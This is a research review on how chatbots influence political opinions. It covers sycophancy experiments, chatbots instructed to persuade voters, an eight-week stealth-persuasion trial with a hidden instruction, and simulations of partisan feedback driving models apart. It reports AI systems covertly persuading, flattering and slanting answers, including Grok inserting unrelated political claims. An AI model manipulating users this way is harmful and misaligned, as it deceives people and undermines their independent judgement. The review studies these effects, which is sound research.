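Most of the political experiments used short, assigned conversations. A small change in someone's opinion might disappear by the next day, or it might grow if they talked to the same chatbot every week. People who look for an agreeable chatbot may already hold firm views, so a survey could find that its users are unusually partisan even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Rathje and colleagues ruled out that explanation for their results by assigning chatbots at random, but many of their participants therefore used a chatbot they might never have chosen.

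*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) studied repeated chatbot use, but for personal advice instead of politics. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day. People with the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it but were not significantly more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. Participants' certainty during the sessions stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

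This is evidence against the idea that each agreeable conversation adds to the effect of the last, but the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, and people could discuss different subjects each time. Someone who repeatedly discusses immigration with a chatbot that remembers their views might respond differently.

The measured effect also depends on the comparison, since an agreeable chatbot may appear to have a large effect if the alternative criticizes the user and little effect if the alternative is impartial. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one. In three experiments on personal conflicts with a total of 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that even one sycophantic conversation increased people's conviction that they were right.

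When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. If the same is true in politics, many users would choose an agreeable chatbot, including some without firm views. Users who already hold extreme views have little room to become more extreme, although agreement could still make them harder to persuade. The effect on people who choose an agreeable chatbot could therefore be smaller than the average effect in experiments, or larger if they trust it more.

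People with weaker views have more room to become extreme, but they give a chatbot less to agree with. In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots adjusted their answers most for users with extreme views. Chatbots may therefore agree most strongly with people whose opinions can't shift much further, which would limit how much their agreement can amplify those opinions.

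## Can a chatbot move users towards its own politics?

Most models lean left when they have no information about the user, and a company can give its chatbot a different lean by changing its instructions or training. If users adopt a chatbot's lean, it could change the minds of people who disagree with it as well as reassure those who agree.

Researchers have mostly measured this influence by asking people to talk to a chatbot instructed to take a side. Such chatbots can be very persuasive. It is much less certain that ordinary chatbots have the same effect, because they are rarely given such instructions and people rarely talk to them about politics.

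### Conversations with a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants played a city mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed their budget to the chatbot, exchanged at least three messages with it, and then submitted a final version.

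Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These are large changes, but the budget was imaginary, and 48% of participants asked the chatbot how it would divide the money. They may have taken its advice on an unfamiliar task without changing their politics.

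The other task covered obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, on which few people have firm opinions. On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a shift to the right compared with the neutral one, among both Democrats and Republicans.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in a harder case, the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support for the candidates, which is more than the average political advertisement achieves. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who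 talked to a chatbot for the candidate they opposed moved between 2.3 and almost 4 points, while a chatbot for their own candidate had little effect on their preference.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects on policy issues. Its three UK experiments covered more than 91,000 conversations, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. When the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, participants moved 8.3 points more than people who had no persuasive conversation. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

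Telling the model about the person it was talking to made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive. Conversation mattered more, since GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked to people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

Training also had a substantial effect on persuasion. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average and raised the smaller one's effect from about 6 points to 9. A company could do the same with a commercial chatbot if it wanted to influence opinion. Ordinary preference training isn't designed to persuade, because a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user changed their mind.

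Vargiu and Nai report that a model that combined every persuasive technique could shift opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. The same techniques made the models less accurate. In the US election experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's claims scored about 22 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris chatbot's on a 100-point scale, although both had instructions to stick to facts.

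### From opinions to votes

Because a person can think better of a candidate without deciding to vote for them, Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. They repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with those who talked to the rival's.

| Country | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in stated intention to vote for that candidate (percentage points) |
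|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine two effects, because one group heard arguments for the candidate while the other heard arguments for the opponent. In the US, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with a chatbot arguing for her, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one arguing for him. In Canada, intention to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with a chatbot arguing for him, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot was instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

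Chatbots did little to change the preferences of people who already agreed with them, but may have made some of these people keener to vote. American supporters of each candidate rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher after talking to a chatbot that favoured their candidate than after talking to one that favoured the rival. Most of the effect was among people who had not already said they were 100% certain to vote. The researchers found no significant overall effect of this kind in Canada.

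All these results are based on what people said they would do, and participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A later paper by Hackenburg and other researchers, *AI can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), is about actions, which are better evidence than stated intentions, though many political actions take less commitment than switching one's vote.

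It is also uncertain how long the changes last. More than a month after the US experiment, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again and estimated that about a third of the immediate change in candidate preference remained. They based this on how much of each person's immediate change persisted in their later answer, but that change could include shifts the chatbot did not cause. A direct comparison of the two groups suggests that about a quarter of the effect remained, too little to distinguish from zero. Intention to vote for Harris was still 3.0 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, but the equivalent difference for Trump had disappeared.

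In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single conversation with GPT-4o shifted participants' policy opinions, and 36–42% of that effect remained a month later.

### Does a chatbot's default lean persuade people?

The partisan chatbots in these experiments argued for one side. Any slant in an ordinary chatbot's answer about what a policy would do may be limited to a few details. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a slant is enough to change opinions.

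An early version of one paper suggested that a chatbot can move users towards its own politics. The researchers recruited 1,500 people online and gave them policy questions. Some had access to a model whose answers to survey questions on the topic were strongly partisan. About two-thirds of users' messages were requests for information. People who used the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer that matched the model's position.

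The revised paper reports an average shift of 3.5 points and attributes it to conversations in which the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side. That instruction moved attitudes by more than 10 points compared with conversations without it. When the models conversed naturally, the researchers detected no persuasive effect, and their results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance would be meaningful.

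A political lean measured by questionnaire is a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people, because a questionnaire makes the model choose a side, which an ordinary question may not do.

However, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports that left-leaning models that had not been instructed to persuade moved US voters towards Joe Biden in the 2024 presidential race. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move further towards Biden when the models' answers favoured him more strongly. Trump supporters tended to support Trump less after answers that favoured Biden only subtly. These two patterns are correlations, and a voter who was already warming to Biden may have asked questions that led to more favourable answers.

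The difference in results may come from the topic. Comparing two politicians leads more naturally to a judgement than discussing a policy question does, and a list of one candidate's scandals can be accurate and still favour the other. The participants in *Hidden Persuaders* also discussed a heavily covered race, so the chatbot may have been reminding them of things they already knew.

Fisher and colleagues found that their neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on topics that liberals tend to support, which may be another effect of a default lean. But they had no comparison group that learned about the topics without a chatbot, so people might have become just as supportive after reading an encyclopedia.

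A chatbot's text can affect people's views even if they never discuss politics with it. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* describes a study in which people read GPT-4o's summaries of history. Summaries with a liberal framing made readers' opinions slightly more liberal, whatever their ideology, while a conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, AI writing suggestions can also nudge people's views even if they ignore the suggestions.

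A reputation for bias may weaken a chatbot's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. In contrast, Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed their chatbot's bias were influenced as much as those who didn't. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and those who noticed may have received more obviously biased answers.

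### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. A company that wanted to influence its users could do it much less obviously. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such subtle influence works over a longer period and in conditions closer to everyday use.

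The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other features of commercial products. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota signed up, and those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences to it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

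In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

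The chatbot was told to raise UBI at most once per conversation, and only if the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. It was then supposed to add one or two sentences for or against the policy. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

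After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 SD (0.05 points on a five-point scale) towards the side the chatbot argued for, with a 95% confidence interval from very close to zero to 0.069 SD. The single overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the overt conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of stealth persuasion by about 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

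### How often persuasion reached users

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economic news story to the chatbot's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

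An experiment that assigns people a political conversation measures the effect on those who have one. To predict the average effect on all users, researchers have to multiply that effect by the share of users who would have such a conversation without being assigned one. If a conversation moves people by 0.36 SD but only one user in ten has one, the average shift across all users is 0.036 SD.

Some mentions in the stealth group did not argue for the assigned side, especially when the chatbot was supposed to oppose UBI. Being in the group raised the chance of receiving the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as they would have in an overt conversation, the group's average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Dividing it by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people who received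 the argument because of the instruction.

Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference. The argument was also shorter in each stealth conversation, where the sentences that named UBI totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. The overt group also answered the survey right after their conversation, while many in the stealth group had last heard about UBI days or weeks earlier. The gap between the two methods would probably have been smaller if the overt group had been surveyed a month after their conversation.

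The hidden instruction was not necessarily weak. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar instruction about social media and paid people to discuss that subject with it. That instruction moved opinions by 0.17 SD.

In ordinary use, people rarely discuss elections with chatbots, which limits the opportunity for persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, so at that rate someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss these topics about once every 20 weeks. About 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up a larger share, 5.75%. Users also differ widely in how often they discuss politics, and those who bring it up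 often probably follow it closely and may be harder to persuade.

### Why the effect didn't grow

If each mention of UBI had added to the effect of earlier ones, the gap between the groups should have widened over time. It showed no sign of widening across seven weekly surveys. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was statistically significant.

A slow increase could have gone unnoticed. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of about 0.035 SD, as large as the effect at the end of the experiment. Most people also had no exposure until the researchers changed the platform in September, so any effect of repeated arguments had only a few weeks to accumulate.

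Fading would also limit the growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new arguments add 0.01 SD each week and 80% of the existing effect survives until the next week. The effect would reach about 0.04 SD after eight weeks, but it could never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 0.05 SD.

Such effects can fade within weeks. In the trial about social media, the 0.17 SD shift had fallen to 0.10 SD three weeks later and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

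The same pattern may hold for UBI. The stealth effect was 0.10 SD among people who had brought up a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.06 SD among those who had done so in the previous week. The researchers did not randomly assign people to bring up these subjects, so those who did may have differed in other ways. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was so small, and nobody knows how long the change in opinions about UBI lasted.

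More exposure did not clearly lead to more persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the stealth effect was no larger among the more exposed users. Both averages are low, so this is weak evidence about a chatbot that argues for the same position every day.

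### How users reacted

Even this restrained approach made the chatbot less popular. People in the stealth group were more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. But the two groups trusted their chatbots about equally and did not detectably differ in how many messages they sent.

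If reactions like these led users to give lower ratings or leave, the loop gain could be negative. But a company that deliberately steered its chatbot could ignore the ratings, and the users who stayed might be those who agreed with the chatbot.

Velez and colleagues also tested how a reward model would score persuasion. For 437 messages where the stealth chatbot's reply had mentioned UBI, they generated a second reply using the overt instruction. A public reward model scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply also mentioned UBI. Training on such scores would tend to favour a brief aside over a sustained argument. When the overt reply didn't mention UBI, the two replies scored about the same, so training might do little to remove the aside.

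### What the field experiment did not test

The stealth chatbot always argued against the user's view, so the experiment did not test repeated agreement. Users don't resist an agreeable chatbot in the same way, and they may bring up politics more often because they enjoy its answers. They could therefore encounter a political lean that matches their own more often than participants encountered the arguments about UBI, and the lean could last longer before anyone complained.

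UBI is also a single policy that was not prominent in the news. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarized issues, where people hold firmer views. But a chatbot with a general lean to the left or right would have far more opportunities to influence users, because it could slant its answers on taxes, crime and immigration without changing the subject. Small shifts on many issues might matter more than a small shift on one, though outside auditors would also have more chances to detect the slant.

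The experiment can't measure how a model's default lean influences users, because all three groups used the same underlying models, DeepSeek and Claude. Any lean these models already had on UBI affected every group and cancelled out in the comparison.

Other features of the study could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be elsewhere. The researchers paid participants to use the chatbot and told them in the consent form that they might see persuasive content. Participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train it to be persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

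### A pull towards the middle

A March 2026 analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* suggests that chatbots' default positions make people more moderate. Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had the main chatbots discuss each one several times with simulated users. According to the news site Hvylya, half of these users had no political background and half had one based on real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots Democrats and Republicans prefer.

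Grok moved users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. Most people shifted slightly in the direction of the chatbot's lean, but those with more extreme views than the chatbot's on the same side shifted back towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch found the same moderating effect on average when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

Burn-Murdoch's analysis assumed how far users' opinions would shift, rather than measuring it in real people. According to James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new position as 80% of their original view plus 20% of the chatbot's. He justified this with the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those used chatbots instructed to persuade, and they did not show that every user moves a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position. The 20% figure is probably much too high for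 ordinary use, because stealth persuasion had little effect and Aldahoul and colleagues detected none in natural conversations.

The formula also makes moderation very likely, whatever the true size of the shift. For example, if three users are at −10 (far left), 0 and +10 (far right), and the chatbot is at −2, one conversation moves them to −8.4, −0.4 and 7.6. Both extreme users have become more moderate, and the distance between them has shrunk from 20 to 16. The average has moved from 0 to −0.4, so the group has also become slightly more left-wing.

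These changes don't always happen together. If the chatbot were at +9, the three users would end up at −6.2, 1.8 and 9.8. The distance between the outer two would again shrink to 16, but the user who started in the centre would now lean right. A chatbot with an extreme position can therefore make moderate users more extreme, but a shared chatbot makes its users' opinions more alike whatever its position. So a chatbot could reduce polarization while also narrowing the range of opinion across a population.

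Mirroring, where the chatbot adjusts its answers to each user's politics, weakens the effect without reversing it. If the chatbot answers at −5 for the far-left user and +1 for the far-right one, both still move inwards, to −9.0 and 8.2. Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch's analysis ignored sycophancy, but according to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch allowed for it by telling the chatbots the politics of some users.

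A more serious problem is that a weighted average can't represent how agreement changes people's views. Under the formula, an answer that exactly matches the user's view leaves it unchanged, and only an answer more extreme than that view can make the user more extreme. Yet Rathje and colleagues found that people's attitudes became more extreme after a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them. The *Financial Times* analysis is useful evidence of where chatbots' answers lie relative to the public's, but its method leaves out the main process by which an agreeable chatbot might amplify a user's politics.

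## Can feedback from politically different audiences drive models apart?

When people with different politics choose different chatbots and each company trains its chatbot on its own users' feedback, the chatbots may move further apart politically and attract even more one-sided audiences. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". They studied it with an experiment on which chatbot people choose, another on how partisan feedback affects a model, and a simulation that combines the two.

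### Which chatbots people choose

Five of the six researchers, led by Michael Heseltine, ran the choice experiment and reported it in a separate paper. In the experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems, including Grok and Claude, and later chose one for a task that paid for accuracy. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether political or general-knowledge questions came first.

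Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid task. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap persisted even though payment gave people a reason to put quality ahead of politics, so many of them may have expected the system closer to their own politics to be more accurate. Payment may not be what widened the gap, because people also had more experience with the systems by the paid task.

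People also tended to stay with the same system. About 71% returned to one they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four. Törnberg and colleagues' figures for the two labelling conditions imply a rate of about 77% with brand names and 65% without.

Similar sorting occurs on social media. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed 1,671,841 fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reactions to fact-checks also split by party when people were told that Grok had written them, but not when they were told that Perplexity had.

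Sorting can be much stronger when the political difference is obvious. When He and colleagues offered people a choice between two fact-checking bots, liberals were 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to pick the left-leaning one. People who chose the right-leaning bot for its politics got slightly less accurate fact-checks.

The gaps in the companion experiment would produce only mildly partisan audiences. If two chatbots competed for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of 10.3 points would split each audience about 55 to 45, and a gap of 19.9 points about 60 to 40.

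### Training two copies on opposite feedback

For the training experiment, Törnberg and colleagues used far more one-sided audiences. They trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse.

The feedback came from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that includes how supporters of each party answered. The researchers chose the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most. For each question, the model wrote eight answers and had to choose one of the survey's options in each. Fifty simulated users then each gave a preferred answer and a rejected one.

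Suppose 55% of Democrats want stricter gun laws, 30% want no change and 15% want looser laws. If the eight answers cover all three options, every simulated Democrat prefers an answer in favor of stricter laws and rejects one in favor of looser laws. The other 45% of real Democrats have no influence, so the simulated parties are much more united than the real ones.

The researchers trained the copies with DPO, then tested them on 160 other questions that also divide the parties, without mentioning the user's politics. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three open models. They also trained two of the models more lightly, going through the data once instead of twice and making adjustments a third as large.

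| Model | Parameters | Different answers after strong training | Different answers after light training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 20.6% | not tested |

The amount of training mattered as well as the audience's politics. Qwen's two copies disagreed on about 65 of the 160 questions after strong training, but on only about 5 after light training. A company could train its chatbot more or less intensively than either version of the experiment, so these figures can't be used to predict how far real chatbots would diverge.

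Copies can disagree without one being more left-wing, so the researchers also measured the direction of the difference. They gave each answer a margin, the share of Democrats who had chosen it minus the share of Republicans who had. In every run of all three models, the copy that received mostly Democratic feedback chose answers with a higher average margin. If the direction were random, a given model would show this result in all five of its runs about 3% of the time.

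The differences in margin were small, however. The values the researchers later used to set up their simulation imply an average of about 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points after strong training. The average is low partly because the copies gave the same answer to most questions, and partly because some changes went against the politics of the feedback. With a different prompt format, the copies still disagreed, but GPT-OSS's answers followed party lines less closely.

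Some of the disagreement may also have come from chance variation in training. The main experiment didn't train any two copies on the same mix of users, which would have shown how often copies disagree anyway. Even training that has nothing to do with politics can change political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear liberal or conservative bias. The consistent direction in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues is therefore better evidence of political learning than the percentage of answers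 that differed.

### Topics left out of training

A model might learn only which answers to give on the subjects it was trained on. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues divided the questions into four areas: foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economics and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration. They trained new copies of the model on three of the areas and tested them only on the fourth.

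Qwen's copies still gave different answers to 39.8% of questions with one prompt format and 33.7% with another. With the first format, their difference in political direction was about two-thirds as large as the difference between copies trained on all four areas. With the second, it was more than four-fifths as large. Feedback about welfare, for instance, could therefore affect Qwen's answers about immigration. A likely reason is that a model has already learned from its pretraining text which political positions tend to go together.

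The other two models transferred what they had learned less reliably. Mistral's copies differed consistently along party lines mainly on economics and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often gave different answers, but the direction of the difference varied with the topic and the prompt. Foreign policy had only eight test questions, so one changed answer moved that result by more than 12 points.

Feedback on one political subject may therefore affect a model's answers on other subjects without giving it a consistent ideology. For example, a model might move left on taxes and hardly change on foreign policy. Users who care about different issues could then disagree about which chatbot best matches their politics.

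### Adding more feedback and mixing audiences

Törnberg and colleagues used a still smaller model, with half a billion parameters, to test what happens when more users give feedback. The copies disagreed on 20.6% of the test questions with 10 simulated users per question, 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The questions and the political mix of users stayed the same. But more users also meant more training examples and longer training, so the result may only confirm that training longer on the same preferences changes a model more.

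A second test replaced a growing share of each copy's partisan audience with users drawn from the whole survey population. As the share of feedback from these users rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, disagreement fell from 31.9% to 21.3%, 16.9%, 10.0% and 3.8%. The average difference in margin fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.9.

The researchers ran each of these conditions only once, but both tests included a condition with 20 users per question and no pooling, which gives an idea of the noise. The settings differed only in the random seed, yet disagreement was 26.9% in one test and 31.9% in the other. A 5-point difference can evidently arise by chance, which makes the increases in the first test less convincing. The fall to 3.8% is much too large to be due to chance.

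The last figure also gives a partial baseline for chance disagreement, which the main experiment lacked. With full pooling, the two copies learned from separate samples of the same population of users and still disagreed on about 6 of 160 questions (about 4%). If chance produced a similar amount of disagreement in the larger models, it would explain only a small part of Qwen's 40.9%, but perhaps a third of Mistral's 12.1%.

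### Feedback from real people

Earlier experiments used DPO to give small models a political lean. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained Llama 3 8B on left-leaning or right-leaning preferences and repeatedly gave it the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places answers on two political scales. Its answers shifted in the direction of the training data. The researchers set out to bias the model, so the result is better evidence of what a company could do on purpose than of what ordinary users' feedback would do.

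In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings of emotional awareness.

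An AI judge scored the copies trained on liberals' ratings about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The two sets of copies did not differ significantly in toxicity. Ali and colleagues did not test political positions, but their experiment shows that ratings from liberals and conservatives can produce different models even when everyone rates the same answers.

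It also shows that when several people rated the same answer, they disagreed in about 85% of cases. Agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two real Democrats may therefore give a model opposite signals, whereas the simulated Democrats in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues always favoured the same option when given the same answers.

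### A simulated market of chatbots

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots to see what might happen if users' choices and the chatbots' training kept influencing each other. Each has a political position from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Half of the users are spread around −0.4 and half around +0.4. The chatbots start close to zero, with small random differences.

In each round, a user at position x gives a chatbot at position z the score

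U = −α|x − z| + ρ

where the bonus ρ applies only if the user chose that chatbot in the previous round. The number α is how much users care about political fit. The chance of choosing a chatbot is e^U for that chatbot divided by the sum of e^U for all four.

Suppose there are only two chatbots, at −0.05 and +0.05, and a user at 0.4. The right-hand chatbot is closer by 0.10. If α is 4 and ρ is zero, the odds that the user chooses it are e^0.4, or 1.49 to 1, a probability of 60%. If α were 1, the probability would be 52%.

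Each user's feedback is their own position plus some random noise. If f is the average feedback from a chatbot's users, its position in the next round is

z_new = z + η(f − z) − λz

The number η sets how strongly the chatbot responds to its audience, and λ sets how strongly regularization pulls every chatbot back towards zero. With η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, a chatbot at 0.05 whose audience averages 0.32 moves to about 0.063.

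An audience split 90 to 10 would give average feedback of 0.32. Two chatbots with fixed audiences of this kind, averaging −0.32 and +0.32, would drift outwards only until the pull of each audience balanced the regularization, at z = f/(1 + λ/η). With these values, they would settle near −0.27 and +0.27. If λ were 0.05, they would settle near −0.16 and +0.16. For audiences split 60 to 40, as in the paid choice task, the average feedback would be only ±0.08, and with the weaker regularization the chatbots would settle near ±0.07.

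In the full simulation, audiences can change. With α at 4, the chatbots moved apart over 100 rounds and their audiences became more politically distinct. This did not require any company to decide to make its chatbot partisan. Small initial differences largely determined the outcome, with a correlation of 0.974 between a chatbot's starting and final positions.

The researchers also shuffled the feedback. Users still chose chatbots by political fit, but their ratings went to a random chatbot. This nearly eliminated the divergence. Giving every chatbot the average feedback of all users had a similar effect. Political sorting therefore drives the simulated chatbots apart only if each one learns from its own audience.

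### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues ran the simulation with many combinations of parameter values to find when the chatbots end up further apart than they started. We can also estimate when this happens by using the approximation below, which we derived from their equations. It is not in their paper, and it holds only while the chatbots are close to the centre and to one another.

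Take a chatbot that is slightly to the right of the average chatbot, by a small amount y. For most right-wing users it is closer than the average chatbot by y, and for most left-wing users it is further away by y. When ρ is zero, right-wing users are then more likely to choose it by a fraction of about αy, and left-wing users are less likely to by the same fraction. The average position of its audience becomes

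f ≈ α × E|x| × y

where E|x| is the users' average distance from the centre, about 0.41 in the simulation. Putting this into the update rule gives

y_new ≈ y × [1 + η(αE|x| − 1) − λ]

The difference grows if the number in square brackets is greater than 1, which means that

α > (1 + λ/η)/E|x|

With η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, the threshold is 1.2/0.41, or about 2.9. Dividing α by the threshold gives the loop gain.

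Training that responds more strongly to users lowers the threshold, and stronger regularization raises it. The training experiments imply values of η between about 0.017 and 0.070, which put the threshold between 3.9 and 2.8 if λ stays at 0.01. If η and λ were both 0.05, the threshold would be about 4.9.

Nobody has measured α. The companion experiment recorded how often Democrats and Republicans chose differently, but the same gap could arise if people care a lot about a small political difference or a little about a large one. Törnberg and colleagues therefore assumed two possible distances. If two chatbots are at −d and +d, a gap of g (as a fraction) implies that α is atanh(g)/d, where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For small gaps, atanh(g) is almost equal to g. The last column of the table adds the loop gain from the approximation above, with η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01.

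| Party gap in choice | Assumed d | α | Approximate loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.35 |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | 0.71 |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | 0.69 |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | 1.38 |

Only the last combination passes the threshold, and the main simulation used a value of α very close to it. For example, a gap of 19.9 points would produce 60-to-40 audiences, whose feedback would hold two chatbots at about ±0.07. That feedback would push the chatbots further apart if people were choosing between chatbots at ±0.05, but would bring them closer together if the chatbots were at ±0.10. Whether the spiral starts therefore depends on how far apart people believed the four systems were, which the experiment did not measure.

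A feedback loop can still amplify a political lean when its gain is below 1. When α is about 2, a one-off random difference between chatbots fades. But if a company gave its chatbot the same lean in every round of training, the loop would make that lean about three times as large.

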